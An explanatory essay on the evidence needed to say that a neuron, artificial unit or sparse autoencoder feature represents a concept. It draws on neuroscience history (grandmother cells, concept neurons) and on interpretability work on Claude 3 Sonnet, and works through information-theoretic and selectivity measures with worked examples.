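# What evidence justifies saying that a network unit represents a concept

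## Units, stimuli and labels: the background

A neural network, whether a brain or a computer program, consists of many simple parts that pass signals to one another. Researchers often name a part after what seems to activate it. For example, they call a cell in a patient's brain a Stonehenge neuron, and a component of a language model (a program that reads and writes text) the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Such names make a network with millions of parts easier to discuss, but they also imply something about what each named part represents. Neuroscientists have argued over claims of that kind since the late 1960s.

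A *unit* is any part of a network whose activity on a given input can be expressed as a single number. A brain cell is a unit because its activity can be measured as a firing rate or a count of spikes, the brief electrical pulses that cells send. Artificial neurons are also units, as are the features that a tool called a sparse autoencoder extracts from a language model. The input, such as a picture or a passage of text, is the *stimulus*, and the number is the unit's *activation* on that stimulus. A *label* is a short description in ordinary language of what the unit is supposed to represent.

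### How a unit gets its label

The procedure is much the same in both fields. A researcher presents many stimuli, records the unit's activation on each, looks for what the stimuli with the strongest responses have in common, and names it.

Epilepsy surgery gives researchers a chance to record from individual human brain cells. When drugs fail to control a patient's seizures, surgeons may implant electrodes to find where the seizures start, and fine wires at the electrode tips pick up the spikes of individual cells. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014) describes a recording session, which lasts about half an hour. The researchers choose pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals, relatives and friends to suit the patient, because cells in this region respond more readily to things that matter personally. A laptop shows about 100 pictures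 for one second each, six times in shuffled order, and the patient presses a key to say whether each picture contains a person. Software then sorts the spikes by shape, since one wire picks up several cells at once, and the researchers look for pictures that made a particular cell fire well above its usual rate.

One cell they found this way was in a patient's left hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe that is involved in memory. It fired about once every two seconds. In a follow-up session, the team showed 12 pictures 35 times each, and 45 percent of the cell's spikes came during the Stonehenge trials, compared with the roughly 8 percent expected from an even spread. The cell is named for Stonehenge because of that contrast, so the name depends on the other eleven pictures as much as on Stonehenge. The method has changed little since. Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026), in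 *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, showed each patient 100 to 150 pictures six times and chose up to twelve for further work by inspecting charts of the spikes.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) followed the same steps for the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model then in commercial use. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a feature has an activation at every token. The team ran a large collection of text through the model, ranked the passages by how strongly each one activated the feature, and read the top 20. One passage was about a park beside the bridge, and another was about a plan to reach the bridge before sunset. Other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and various monuments also activated the feature, but more weakly,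 so the label describes the strong activations better than the weak ones.

People cannot read passages for millions of features, so much of this naming is now automatic. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review, describes pipelines that gather the inputs that activate each feature most strongly and infer the concept from them.

### Neurons with several meanings

Templeton's team named features rather than the model's own neurons because neurons had turned out to be hard to name. An artificial neuron takes in numbers from other parts of the network, multiplies each by a weight set in training, adds the products, and passes the total through a fixed function, often one that turns negative totals into zero. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* points out that a person can follow this arithmetic exactly and still not know why the network behaves as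 it does.

When researchers check what each neuron responds to, they often find a mix of unrelated things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests, the messages a browser sends to request a web page (*Towards Monosemanticity*). A well-known neuron in an image classifier responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes further cases from a 2024 study by Dreyer and colleagues, in which one neuron responded to lipstick and wild boars and another to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks.

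Researchers call such neurons *polysemantic*, and a unit with a single meaning *monosemantic*. The line between the two is not sharp. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes a polysemantic neuron, active for dice and for poetry, from a "faceted" one, active for knives, forks and spoons, which are all cutlery. The paper calls this distinction subjective because no one has a formal account of shared meaning. Even the neuron that responds to clock faces, combination locks and birds may be less mixed than it looks, since clock faces and combination locks are both round dials with marks around the edge, although birds don't fit that description.

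Geometry partly explains why a single neuron can respond to a mixture of concepts. The activations of a layer of neurons are a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. A concept could correspond to any direction in that space, and little forces it to lie along an axis. The fixed function inside each neuron pushes concepts somewhat towards the axes, but not enough to eliminate these mixtures.

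According to the *superposition* hypothesis, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Suppose a network has two neurons and represents three concepts. Concept A activates the first neuron at strength 1, concept B activates the second at strength 1, and concept C activates both at 0.7. If only one concept is present at a time, the pair of values identifies it. The first neuron alone does not, because it is active for both A and C. When A and B occur together, the resulting pair (1, 1) looks just like a strong C. The scheme therefore suits concepts that are rarely present, and most concepts are absent from any given sentence. With more neurons, a network can fit in a great many directions that are nearly at right angles. As *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) explains, activating one feature then also activates others slightly.

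Neurons can also become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues found this when they tried to train models without it, and they explain why with a small calculation. Suppose that a model has one neuron that is either on or off, and that text comes in four equally common contexts, each followed by its own next token. If the neuron fires for the first context only, the model predicts that token perfectly and must guess among three tokens the rest of the time. Its average error, in the measure that language models train on, is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two of the contexts, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the error is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the second arrangement, in which the neuron has two unrelated meanings. The team stopped trying to build a model whose neurons each had one meaning and instead worked on decomposing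 a model that was already trained.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, small network that learns to rewrite the activations of the first as a combination of a few entries from a large learned set. The entries are the *features*. Write *x* for the list of activations at one token. The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, computes an activation for each feature *i*:

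*fᵢ(x)* = max(0, *wᵢ · x* + *bᵢ*)

where the weights *wᵢ* and the offset *bᵢ* come from training. The second half, the decoder, gives each feature a direction *dᵢ* in the original space and rebuilds the activations by adding the directions up, each in proportion to its feature's activation:

*x̂* = *b* + Σ *fᵢ(x) dᵢ*

Training minimises the squared distance between *x* and *x̂* plus a penalty, λ Σ *fᵢ(x)* ‖*dᵢ*‖, on the total activation of the features. This favours accurate reconstructions that use little feature activation, and the constant λ sets the balance between the two aims.

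In the two-neuron example, an autoencoder could rebuild concept C, the pair (0.7, 0.7), from the directions for A and B, with a total activation of 1.4. With a third feature that points diagonally, it could rebuild the same pair from that feature alone, with a total activation of about 1. The penalty is lower in the second case, so training on enough examples of C will tend to produce a separate feature for it.

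Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a layer of 512 neurons and concentrated on a run with 4,096 features. One of the features responded to text in Arabic script. They then checked the 20 strongest examples for each neuron, and only one example across all 512 neurons contained Arabic. The neuron whose activity tracked the feature most closely responded to a mixture of non-English languages, so anyone inspecting the neurons one by one would have missed the Arabic.

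Templeton and colleagues trained sets of up to about 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. They inspected 50 random neurons and 50 random features by hand. The neurons typically responded in several unrelated contexts, and the features were markedly easier to interpret. Activations rebuilt from the features accounted for at least 65 percent of the variation in the layer's original activations, so up to 35 percent of that variation could lie outside the features.

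Newer designs enforce sparsity more directly. The designs in *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) either set every activation below a learned threshold to zero or keep only a fixed number of the largest. The same paper calls the idea that features come closer than neurons to having one meaning each a "motivating hypothesis". That description is right, because nothing in the training objective refers to meaning. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues also treat every feature description as a hypothesis. They add that a concept may be spread over several features or absorbed into a more specialised one, so an inactive feature does not show that the concept is absent. For example, the Arabic feature did not fire on several instances of the prefix "al-" ("the"), and a different Arabic feature fired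 at exactly those places.

### Grandmother cells and the older dispute

Neuroscientists were the first to ask whether one unit can stand for a concept. Gross (2002), in *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"*, traces the serious version of the idea to the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski. In 1967 Konorski predicted single neurons that would respond to faces, hands, emotional expressions or places, and called them gnostic units. He had three kinds of evidence. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found that cells in a cat's visual system are more selective at each successive stage of processing. Monkeys with damage to the lower temporal lobe could no longer tell objects apart by sight. And some patients with brain injuries lost one kind of recognition, such as that of faces, while keeping others.

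The popular version of this idea, the grandmother cell, began as a joke in a 1969 lecture by Jerome Lettvin at MIT. In his story, a neurosurgeon finds about 18,000 cells that respond only to a mother, whether she appears in person, in caricature or upside down. He removes them all from the brain of Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of Philip Roth's novel. Afterwards Portnoy remembers food his mother cooked but not her, though he still understands what a mother is. The surgeon then moves on to grandmother cells. The term came to mean a hypothetical neuron that stands for one concept and nothing else, although in the story thousands of cells respond to the same concept.

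Horace Barlow's 1972 article on a "neuron doctrine" for perceptual psychology took a position in between. Barlow argued that a percept has too many aspects for one cell to represent, but that a small number of cells might manage it. He called them cardinal cells because cardinals rank below popes and are more numerous, adapting William James's 1890 term "pontifical" cell, a single cell to which all of consciousness would attach. *Ensemble coding* is at the far end, with no cell that detects grandmother. One cell responds to wrinkles, another to white hair, a third to several different old women, and only the pattern across all of them identifies her.

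Gross's laboratory at MIT had by then reported cells in monkeys that responded selectively to hands and faces. Gross disagrees with the many people who took these for grandmother cells, because even the most selective face cells usually respond, though more weakly, to a variety of faces. He suggests that an ensemble of near-grandmother cells may represent a particular grandmother.

Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, thinks the idea of a grandmother cell failed because no one defined it precisely. It was unclear whether the cell should respond to one particular grandmother or to any grandmother, and whether it should respond to her voice as well as her face. On Barwich's account, neuroscientists largely forgot the idea without disproving it, and it lasted partly because even Hubel, who doubted that such a cell existed, admitted he had no good alternative. Barwich also insists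 that gnostic units were a different idea, closer to *sparse coding*, in which a small group of cells represents a concept and each cell may respond to other things as well. Gross calls gnostic units and grandmother cells virtually identical. His history makes Barwich's distinction hard to maintain, since Konorski was extending the same step-by-step hierarchy that she blames for the grandmother cell.

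*A theory of the brain* (Roy, 2012) calls a representation *localist* if each unit has a meaning that does not depend on what the other units are doing. It calls a representation *distributed* if each concept is a pattern over several units and each unit takes part in several concepts. By these definitions, a sparse autoencoder is an attempt to translate a distributed representation over neurons into a roughly localist one over features.

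Roy argues that localist units are common in the brain, and answers the objection that real cells respond to more than one thing with an example from a classic computer model of reading. The unit for a letter becomes active for every word that contains the letter, yet it still means that letter. This reply is sound up to a point, because the many stimuli that activate a cell may fit a single description that no one has found. But the reading model's designers chose which letter each unit stood for. In a brain or a trained language model, someone has to infer a unit's meaning from its responses, and that inference can be no more reliable than the sample of responses it is based on.

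### How much of a network anyone gets to see

Studies of the brain can use only a small sample of the possible stimuli. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (2005), the study that made a "Jennifer Aniston neuron" famous, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues recorded about 47 units per session and showed about 94 pictures in a typical first session. They wrote that they could explore only "a tiny portion of stimulus space". Niediek and colleagues recorded 1,415 units from 17 patients, and 339 of the units responded to at least one picture. They note that any of the others might have responded if its preferred concept had been among the pictures.

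Experiments on a language model avoid most of these limits. A researcher can record every neuron at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and test any input. A model also gives essentially the same activation each time it receives the same text, so researchers don't need to show each stimulus six times and average out the noise. Bricken and colleagues compared activations over about 40 million examples to find the neuron that best matched their Arabic feature.

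Unlike brain cells, which exist whether or not anyone records them, features depend on the autoencoder that someone chose to train. In the set of about one million features for Claude 3 Sonnet, one feature responds to popular tourist attractions, including the Eiffel Tower, the Sistine Chapel and the Golden Gate Bridge. The set of 34 million has a feature specifically for the bridge. Anthropic compares the number of features to a knob that changes the resolution of the picture.

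Researchers also cannot test a unit on every possible input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible sequences of ten tokens, and language models read passages thousands of times longer. In the largest set of features for Claude 3 Sonnet, about 65 percent, or 22 million, never became active over a test sample of 10 million tokens. Templeton and colleagues call these features "dead" and expect better training to reduce their number. Many probably do nothing, but a feature that responds only to something very rare could also stay inactive over 10 million tokens. Similarly, a brain cell that responds to none of a hundred pictures may still have a preferred stimulus.

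## Stating what the label claims

*Mental Representation* (Martínez, 2025) defines mental representations as entities inside a cognitive system that stand for other things, often outside it. Nobody can directly observe that a unit stands for X, so in practice "this unit represents X" means whatever the evidence behind it supports. A researcher may have shown that the unit's activation reveals whether X is present, that little besides X changes the activation, that X affects the unit in the same way whatever form it appears in, or that the rest of the network relies on the unit for information about X. Any of these can be true without the others.

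*Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2026) calls these four properties *sensitivity*, *specificity*, *invariance* and *functionality*. Its example is the fusiform face area, a region of the human brain that neuroscientists say represents faces. The region is sensitive to faces if its activity carries information about them, and specific to faces if most changes in its activity occur only when the face changes. It is invariant if it responds to a face regardless of position or lighting, and functional if other processes in the brain use the information. The first three properties have formulas from information theory, while functionality concerns cause and effect.

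### Entropy and mutual information

*Entropy* measures how uncertain a quantity is before anyone observes it. If *x* can take the values *xᵢ* with probabilities *p(xᵢ)*, its entropy is

*H(x)* = −Σ *p(xᵢ)* log₂ *p(xᵢ)*

and the result is in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. Something that happens 1 percent of the time has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, because anyone who always guesses that it won't happen will nearly always be right. The conditional entropy *H(x|y)* is the average uncertainty about *x* that remains once *y* is known. *Mutual information* is the difference that knowing *y* makes:

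*I(x; y)* = *H(x)* − *H(x|y)*

The mutual information between *x* and *y* is zero when they are independent, and *x* carries as much information about *y* as *y* does about *x*.

Now let *s* be the feature of the stimulus that the label names, *r* the unit's activation, and *n* any other feature of the stimulus. The definitions are:

- sensitivity = *I(s; r)* / *H(s)*
- specificity = *I(s; r)* / *H(r)*
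- invariance = 1 − *I(n; r|s)* / *H(r|s)*

All three measures run from 0 to 1. Sensitivity is the share of the uncertainty about the concept that the unit's activation removes. At 1, an observer could determine the concept from the unit's activation without error. Specificity is the share of the unit's variation that the concept explains, so random noise and anything else that drives the unit lower it. Among stimuli with the same value of *s*, the unit's activation will still vary somewhat, and invariance is the share of that variation that *n* does not explain.

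High sensitivity is easy to find. The brain can lose information about a stimulus as it processes it but cannot add any, so early visual areas carry at least as much information from the eye about an object as the later areas that depend on them. Researchers can decode an object's category from those early areas with a sophisticated enough model. Later areas are more specific to the category and less affected by the object's orientation.

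Low sensitivity doesn't rule out a representation either. Pohl and colleagues give the example of people who are bad at telling trees apart and often mistake other trees for beeches. When these people represent a tree as a beech, the representation is an unreliable sign of the species, but it may still track the species better than it tracks anything else.

### The same unit with common and rare concepts

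Suppose a unit is either active or inactive, and is active on 90 percent of the stimuli that contain the concept (its hit rate) and on 10 percent of those that don't (its false-alarm rate). The table gives the results for two sets of stimuli, one in which half contain the concept and one in which 1 percent do.

| | Half contain the concept | 1 percent contain the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the concept, *H(s)* | 1.000 | 0.081 |
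| Uncertainty about the unit, *H(r)* | 1.000 | 0.494 |
| Uncertainty about the unit once the concept is known, *H(r\|s)* | 0.469 | 0.469 |
| Mutual information, *H(r)* − *H(r\|s)* | 0.531 | 0.025 |
| Sensitivity | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Specificity | 0.53 | 0.05 |

In both columns, the unit activates for 90 percent of the stimuli that contain the concept and 10 percent of those that don't. But when the concept is rare, most of the activations come from stimuli without it. If 10 of 1,000 stimuli contain the concept, the unit activates for 9 of them and for 99 of the other 990. The concept therefore explains only about 7 percent of the variance in the unit's activity.

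In medical testing, sensitivity is the hit rate and specificity is the share of negative cases that test negative. By these definitions, both would be 90 percent for this unit, however rare the concept was. Someone who read "specificity 0.05" in the medical sense would conclude that the unit fires on 95 percent of irrelevant stimuli, when it fires on 10 percent.

The formulas also don't distinguish a unit that turns on when the concept appears from one that turns off. A unit with a hit rate of 10 percent and a false-alarm rate of 90 percent, which is usually off when the concept is present, would score exactly the same as the unit in the table. Anyone who uses a label to mean that the unit turns on for the concept has to say so separately.

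How finely the label divides the world matters too. *Desiderata of evidence for representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the framework, compares a continuous scale of ripeness with a simple division of apples into those ripe enough to eat and the rest. Suppose that apples come in eight equally common grades of ripeness, that the top four are ripe enough to eat, and that a unit is active for exactly those four. If the label is "ripe enough to eat", sensitivity is 1. If the label is "degree of ripeness", the unit removes one of the 3 bits of uncertainty, so sensitivity is a third.

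The right mix of stimuli depends on the purpose. Pohl and colleagues report that neurons that respond to sound have scored higher on specificity with naturally distributed sounds than with unnatural ones, which may mean that their code suits the sounds an animal normally hears. Researchers who study how the brain represents number instead build artificial sets of pictures in which the number of items, their size and their spacing vary as independently as possible, because these tend to change together in ordinary scenes.

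### Ripe apples and red apples

The formulas can only take account of features included in the analysis. Pohl and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined experiment in which a participant looks at apples and decides whether to eat each one, while researchers look for a neural response that represents ripeness. Suppose they find a response that actually tracks colour, and that red apples of the variety they use tend to be ripe and green ones unripe. The response will carry information about ripeness, and researchers who ignore colour will wrongly label it as representing ripeness.

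In the extreme case, every ripe apple is red, every unripe one is green, and the response occurs for every red apple and no green one. Sensitivity and specificity to ripeness are then both 1. Invariance to colour is undefined, because the response doesn't vary among apples of the same ripeness and the formula divides zero by zero. Such data can't show whether the response is to ripeness or to colour.

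The remedy is to include a variety that can be green when ripe. With equal numbers of ripe red, ripe green, unripe red and unripe green apples, the same response has a sensitivity to ripeness of 0 and an invariance to colour of 0. Only the choice of fruit has changed, not how the participant's brain works.

A feature in a language model could get a false label in the same way. If every deceptive passage in a test set contained the word "lie" and no honest passage did, a feature that responded to the word would look like a perfect detector of deception. Researchers can test for this explanation only if they think of it, and they can't list every possible explanation.

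It is still unclear whether neurons in the parietal cortex, towards the top and back of the brain, represent number specifically. These neurons respond to how many items a picture contains. Some studies found that their responses did not depend on low-level visual features, on whether the number appeared as a symbol, or on whether people saw or heard it. But one brain-imaging study found that the number an area responded to most depended on the size of the items, and another found that number and the printed size of numerals both affected activity in overlapping areas. The region may therefore represent a blend of number and physical size. Pohl and colleagues suggest that these findings could be reconciled if the neurons represent number specifically only when the task requires it. If so, the label "number" is too narrow for other tasks.

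### Use and error

A unit could score well on all three formulas and still have no effect. In the apple experiment, activity might spill over from the area that represents ripeness into a neighbouring area that plays no part in the decision. The neighbouring area's activity would then carry information about ripeness and predict whether the participant eats the apple. Functionality excludes such cases. It is a causal property, so the best evidence for it comes from changing the unit's activity and seeing what else changes.

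Philosophers have reached a similar condition. According to Shea, there is not yet a strong consensus about the nature of representation, but many explanations that rely on it share a structure. In these explanations, something inside the system has a relation to the world that the system can exploit, such as a correlation, and takes part in internal processes that help perform some task.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses a map of Toronto to explain why correlation is not enough for representation. The map carries information about the city's streets and about which inks the printer had in stock. It represents only the streets, because nobody who navigates with it uses the information about the inks. Without a requirement that the information be used, nearly everything would represent nearly everything else. According to Akagi's *Representation Re-construed*,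 the philosopher William Ramsey objects that cognitive scientists often call a state a representation of something merely because that thing regularly and reliably causes it, a standard by which even a Venus flytrap represents its prey.

Many philosophers add that a representation must be able to be wrong. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) contrasts this with a common use of "information", in which information is always true. In this sense, smoke carries the information that there is a fire only if there is one. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that the philosopher Fred Dretske used the word in this strict sense, and that misrepresentation would be impossible if every representation had to carry such information. Mutual information allows for errors because it is an average over many stimuli. If the concept is present in half the stimuli, the unit in the table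 carries about half a bit even though it is wrong one time in ten.

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), Harding turns these ideas into three conditions for language models. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the model uses that information to perform its task, and if the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. Harding states the conditions for patterns, of which a single unit's activation is the simplest case.

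Using information about a property means more than affecting the output. For example, a model might continue "the man with the children" with "is" at 99 percent probability and "are" at 1 percent. If the model uses information about whether the subject is singular, removing that information should push the two verbs towards equal probability. A shift to 99 percent "was" and 1 percent "were" would not be evidence of such use, even if it made the model's predictions worse, because the model would still predict a singular verb.

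Harding illustrates misrepresentation with a hypothetical case in which BERT, a language model from Google, wrongly marks "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. To test whether the model misclassified "waltzes" as a verb, a researcher would edit the activations to indicate a noun and leave other information unchanged. If the model then assigns a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the original activations misrepresented the word's part of speech. Activations that carried no information about parts of speech could not have done so, because they would not have represented the word's part of speech at all.

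### A unit that fires by mistake

For any label, other labels can fit the same record of activity, and these conditions help to choose among them. For example, people who press on their closed eyes see patches of light, because pressure makes cells in the retina fire. A record of what makes those cells fire fits both the label "light", with some mistakes, and the label "light or pressure", with none. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa, in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, point out that scientists say the cells represent light, since only the response to light is relevant to the cells' role in seeing. The person's experience supports that choice, because when pressure causes the activity, the brain mistakenly treats it as a sign of light.

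Suppose a unit in a captioning model is labeled "wolf" and is strongly active on a photograph of a husky. A defender of the label can call this a mistake, while a critic can say that the unit represents wolf-like animals and responded correctly. If the caption reads "a wolf in the snow", and lowering the unit's activation changes it to "a dog in the snow", the defender has a good case, because the rest of the model was using the activation as evidence of a wolf. If the original caption said "dog", the defender's case is weaker, though other units may have outweighed this one.

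A researcher should fix the label before looking at the false alarms. One who widens it after each false alarm (from "wolf" to "wolf or husky" to "wolf, husky or grey coat") can end up with no false alarms left, but only because the label has been fitted to past results and predicts nothing new.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) considers error redundant as a condition for deciding whether a model has beliefs. Yetman rejects the condition because correct and incorrect representation don't explain success and failure by themselves. A driver who stays on the highways will do as well with a map that shows only the highways correctly as with a perfect one, and someone who reads an accurate map with the compass upside down will get lost every time. That is true, but Harding asks only that error be possible, and Yetman's own faulty map meets that condition because it gets the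 side streets wrong. The condition is worth keeping when checking a label, because the person checking then has to say which activations would count as mistakes.

### Whether the word is too unsettled to carry standards

A more general objection is that "representation" is too vague a term to test a label against. In *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences* (2023), Favela and Machery surveyed how researchers apply the word. One of the survey's organisers told The Transmitter (2025) that it went to a few thousand people and received about 800 responses from philosophers of mind, psychologists, neuroscientists and other cognitive scientists. Pohl and colleagues cite the survey as evidence that neuroscientists are highly uncertain about which findings count as evidence for a representation. Some critics want to make the word more precise, and others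 would drop it.

Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa reply that the ambiguity is a normal part of unfinished science. Neuroscientists don't yet know whether the best explanations of memory or perception will be about single neurons, whole networks or changes over time, so they can't say exactly what a representation has to be. A definition adopted now would suggest more precision than the evidence allows. Favela and Machery mention a similar option in the 2024 précis of their study, and observe that biologists have kept the concept of the gene although it too is unclear.

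This is a fair defence of the word, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether a particular label is right. Pohl and colleagues offer a more useful answer by defining four relations that researchers can test one at a time, without trying to settle what a representation ultimately is. In the dispute about number, the two sides disagree about whether the parietal response is invariant to size, but both assume that invariance matters. A sceptic about the word can therefore drop it and state which of the four relations they mean, so that others can test the claim against that relation.

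### Grading the evidence for a feature

Lamsiyah and colleagues distinguish four claims that researchers make about a sparse autoencoder feature and grade the evidence for each.

| Claim about the feature | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The description fits | Selected examples that activate the feature | The description predicts activation on unseen examples, both with and without the concept | It survives hard negatives and counterexamples, and distinguishes the feature from similar ones |
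| The feature predicts or diagnoses something | A correlation in the training data | Good predictions on held-out data, compared with a relevant baseline | Tests of generalisation and calibration, equal supervision for rival methods, and checks for confounding and leaked data |
| The feature has a role in the model's mechanism | Features that are active together, or changes in behaviour without adequate controls | A targeted intervention has the predicted effect | Controlled changes of meaning, controls for reconstruction error, and tests of other pathways |
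| The feature can control behaviour on a task | A few selected successes | Improvement over a baseline, with a check on other abilities | Matched baselines and feature selection, and tests of robustness, side effects and persistence |

Hard negatives are stimuli that lack the concept but resemble stimuli that have it. Reconstruction error is the part of the model's activations that the autoencoder fails to rebuild.

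A label based only on a feature's top 20 passages belongs in the weak column of the first row until someone tests it on other text.

Each row is a separate claim, and strong evidence for one doesn't establish another. A feature can predict a passage's sentiment even if the model never uses that feature to judge sentiment. A feature can also help steer a model towards a style of reasoning while responding only to a phrase that often accompanies such reasoning. The fourth claim is then true, but a description such as "abstract reasoning" is false. Of the four dimensions used by Pohl and colleagues, sensitivity, specificity and invariance correspond to the first row, and functionality corresponds to the third. None corresponds to the fourth, because steering a model with a feature doesn't establish that the model itself relies on it.

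The table contains no numbers. It includes the test of whether a description predicts activation on unseen examples, but not how accurate the predictions must be or how common the concept should be among those examples. In the calculation above, changing the concept's frequency alone moved a unit's specificity from 0.53 to 0.05.

### A form for a complete claim

A label of one or two words leaves most of this unsaid. A complete claim names the unit and the concept and fills in four more blanks:

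*On [range of inputs], [unit] is active above [threshold] when [concept] is present and rarely otherwise, whatever the value of [what may vary], and the network uses this activity to [use].*

For an invented feature labelled "deception", the full claim might be: "In English conversations between customers and sales assistants, feature 1,204 has an activation above 3 when the assistant says something it has been told is false, and rarely otherwise. This holds whatever the product and whether or not the word 'lie' appears. The model uses this activation to predict how the customer will reply." This is clumsier than the one-word label, but a critic can test it by looking for honest conversations that activate the feature, or deceptive ones about a different product that don't.

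The right label can depend on the threshold. The name of the bridge describes the Golden Gate Bridge feature well at a high threshold, but "famous landmarks" may be a better description at a low one.

The blank for use should name a task, since a model may use a unit for one task and not for another. Harding's conditions apply to one task at a time. Yetman objects that a representation ought to help explain behaviour across many tasks, as a map of Toronto helps with any journey in the city. Anyone making that broader claim can list several tasks in the blank, but then needs evidence from more than one of them.

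A claim can also leave blanks empty, as long as they are marked as empty. A claim based on the follow-up session with the Stonehenge cell should leave the last two blanks empty. The session could not show whether the cell would respond to Stonehenge from another angle or to its written name, and a recording alone cannot show what the patient's brain did with the spikes.

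## Measuring how selective a unit is

A unit is selective for a concept if it is active when the concept is present and rarely otherwise, which anyone with a set of labelled stimuli can check by counting. Given a threshold for "active", every stimulus is a hit (concept present, unit active), a miss (present, inactive), a false alarm (absent, active) or a correct rejection (absent, inactive). Most measures of selectivity combine these four counts, and different measures can give very different results for the same unit.

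### Six animals and one neuron

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate the problem with an imaginary neuron and six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active for the first three only, so the right label is "pet". The main measures are:

- **Hit rate:** hits / (hits + misses).
- **False-alarm rate:** false alarms / (false alarms + correct rejections).
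- **Precision:** hits / (hits + false alarms), the share of activating stimuli that contain the concept.
- **F1:** 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms), an average of hit rate and precision that is low if either is low.
- **Intersection over union (IoU):** hits / (hits + misses + false alarms).
- **Area under the ROC curve (AUC):** the ROC curve plots hit rate against false-alarm rate as the threshold falls from the highest activation to the lowest. The area under it is the probability that a random stimulus with the concept activates the unit more than a random stimulus without it, with ties counting as half. Neuroscientists use the same area for human brain cells.
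- **Correlation:** the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the unit's activation and a variable that is 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent.

The table applies them to five labels for the pets neuron. "Mammal" is an addition to the original example.

| Label | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Precision | F1 | IoU | AUC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
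| cat | 1 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| pet | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| mammal | 0.60 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| animal | 0.50 | – | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | – | – |

For "dog", there are two hits, no misses, one false alarm (the cat) and three correct rejections. The dashes appear because every picture shows an animal, so there are no pictures without that concept to compare.

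Hit rate is perfect for "dog" and "cat", which are too narrow, and precision is perfect for "mammal" and "animal", which are too broad. F1 and IoU are both highest for "pet". These two measures always rank labels in the same order because F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU).

In the original paper, Oikarinen and colleagues swap two of these names. They treat the label as a prediction of the neuron's activity, and the activity as the ground truth. They therefore use "recall" for the share of activating stimuli that contain the concept, which is called precision here, and "precision" for the hit rate. Their "AUC" is reversed in the same way, and they call the usual one "inverse AUC". They call the choice of direction arbitrary, and other papers on neurons make the opposite choice.

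### Butterfly and bus detectors

Disagreement between measures had already caused a dispute about image classifiers. In 2015, Zhou and colleagues took the 60 images that activated a unit most and asked people what they had in common. If more than 75 percent showed the same thing, the unit was an "object detector", and they found many. In 2018, Morcos and colleagues used *class-conditional mean activity*, which compares a unit's mean activation on one class of images, μ_A, with its mean on all the others, μ_B:

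(μ_A − μ_B) / (μ_A + μ_B)

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any ‘object detectors’ in the hidden layers of CNNs*, applied both measures and several stricter ones to the same units. They worked mainly with AlexNet, a neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. They recorded about 5,200 units from its last three hidden layers, using only the 721,536 photographs that it classified correctly.

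The strictest measure was *localist selectivity*, which requires every image of a class to activate the unit more than any image outside the class does. No unit met it. A graded version gives the share of a class's images that activate the unit more than every image outside the class does, and the best unit in the network scored 8 percent. Another measure, *maximum informedness*, is the largest difference between hit rate and false-alarm rate at any threshold.

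The two older measures gave a very different impression. In the last hidden layer, 14 units had a precision above 0.9, and 1,487 of the 2,239 units tested had a class-conditional mean activity above 0.9.

One unit, in the first of the two fully connected hidden layers, shows how this can happen. Of the 60 images that activated it most, 59 were Monarch butterflies, so it easily passes as a Monarch detector. But the collection contained 1,241 Monarchs, and 72 of them did not activate the unit at all. The paper's counts give these rates at two thresholds:

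| Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 60 strongest activations | 5% | about 1 in 720,000 | 98% |
| Any activation above zero | 94% | about 17% | about 1% |

The unit misses nearly all the Monarchs at the high threshold, and at the low threshold nearly all the images that activate it are not Monarchs. Gale and colleagues report a "false-alarm rate" above 99 percent at the threshold with the greatest informedness, but they use the term for the share of activating images that were not Monarchs, or one minus precision. The false-alarm rate as defined above was far lower. The two differ so much because other photographs outnumbered Monarchs by about 580 to 1.

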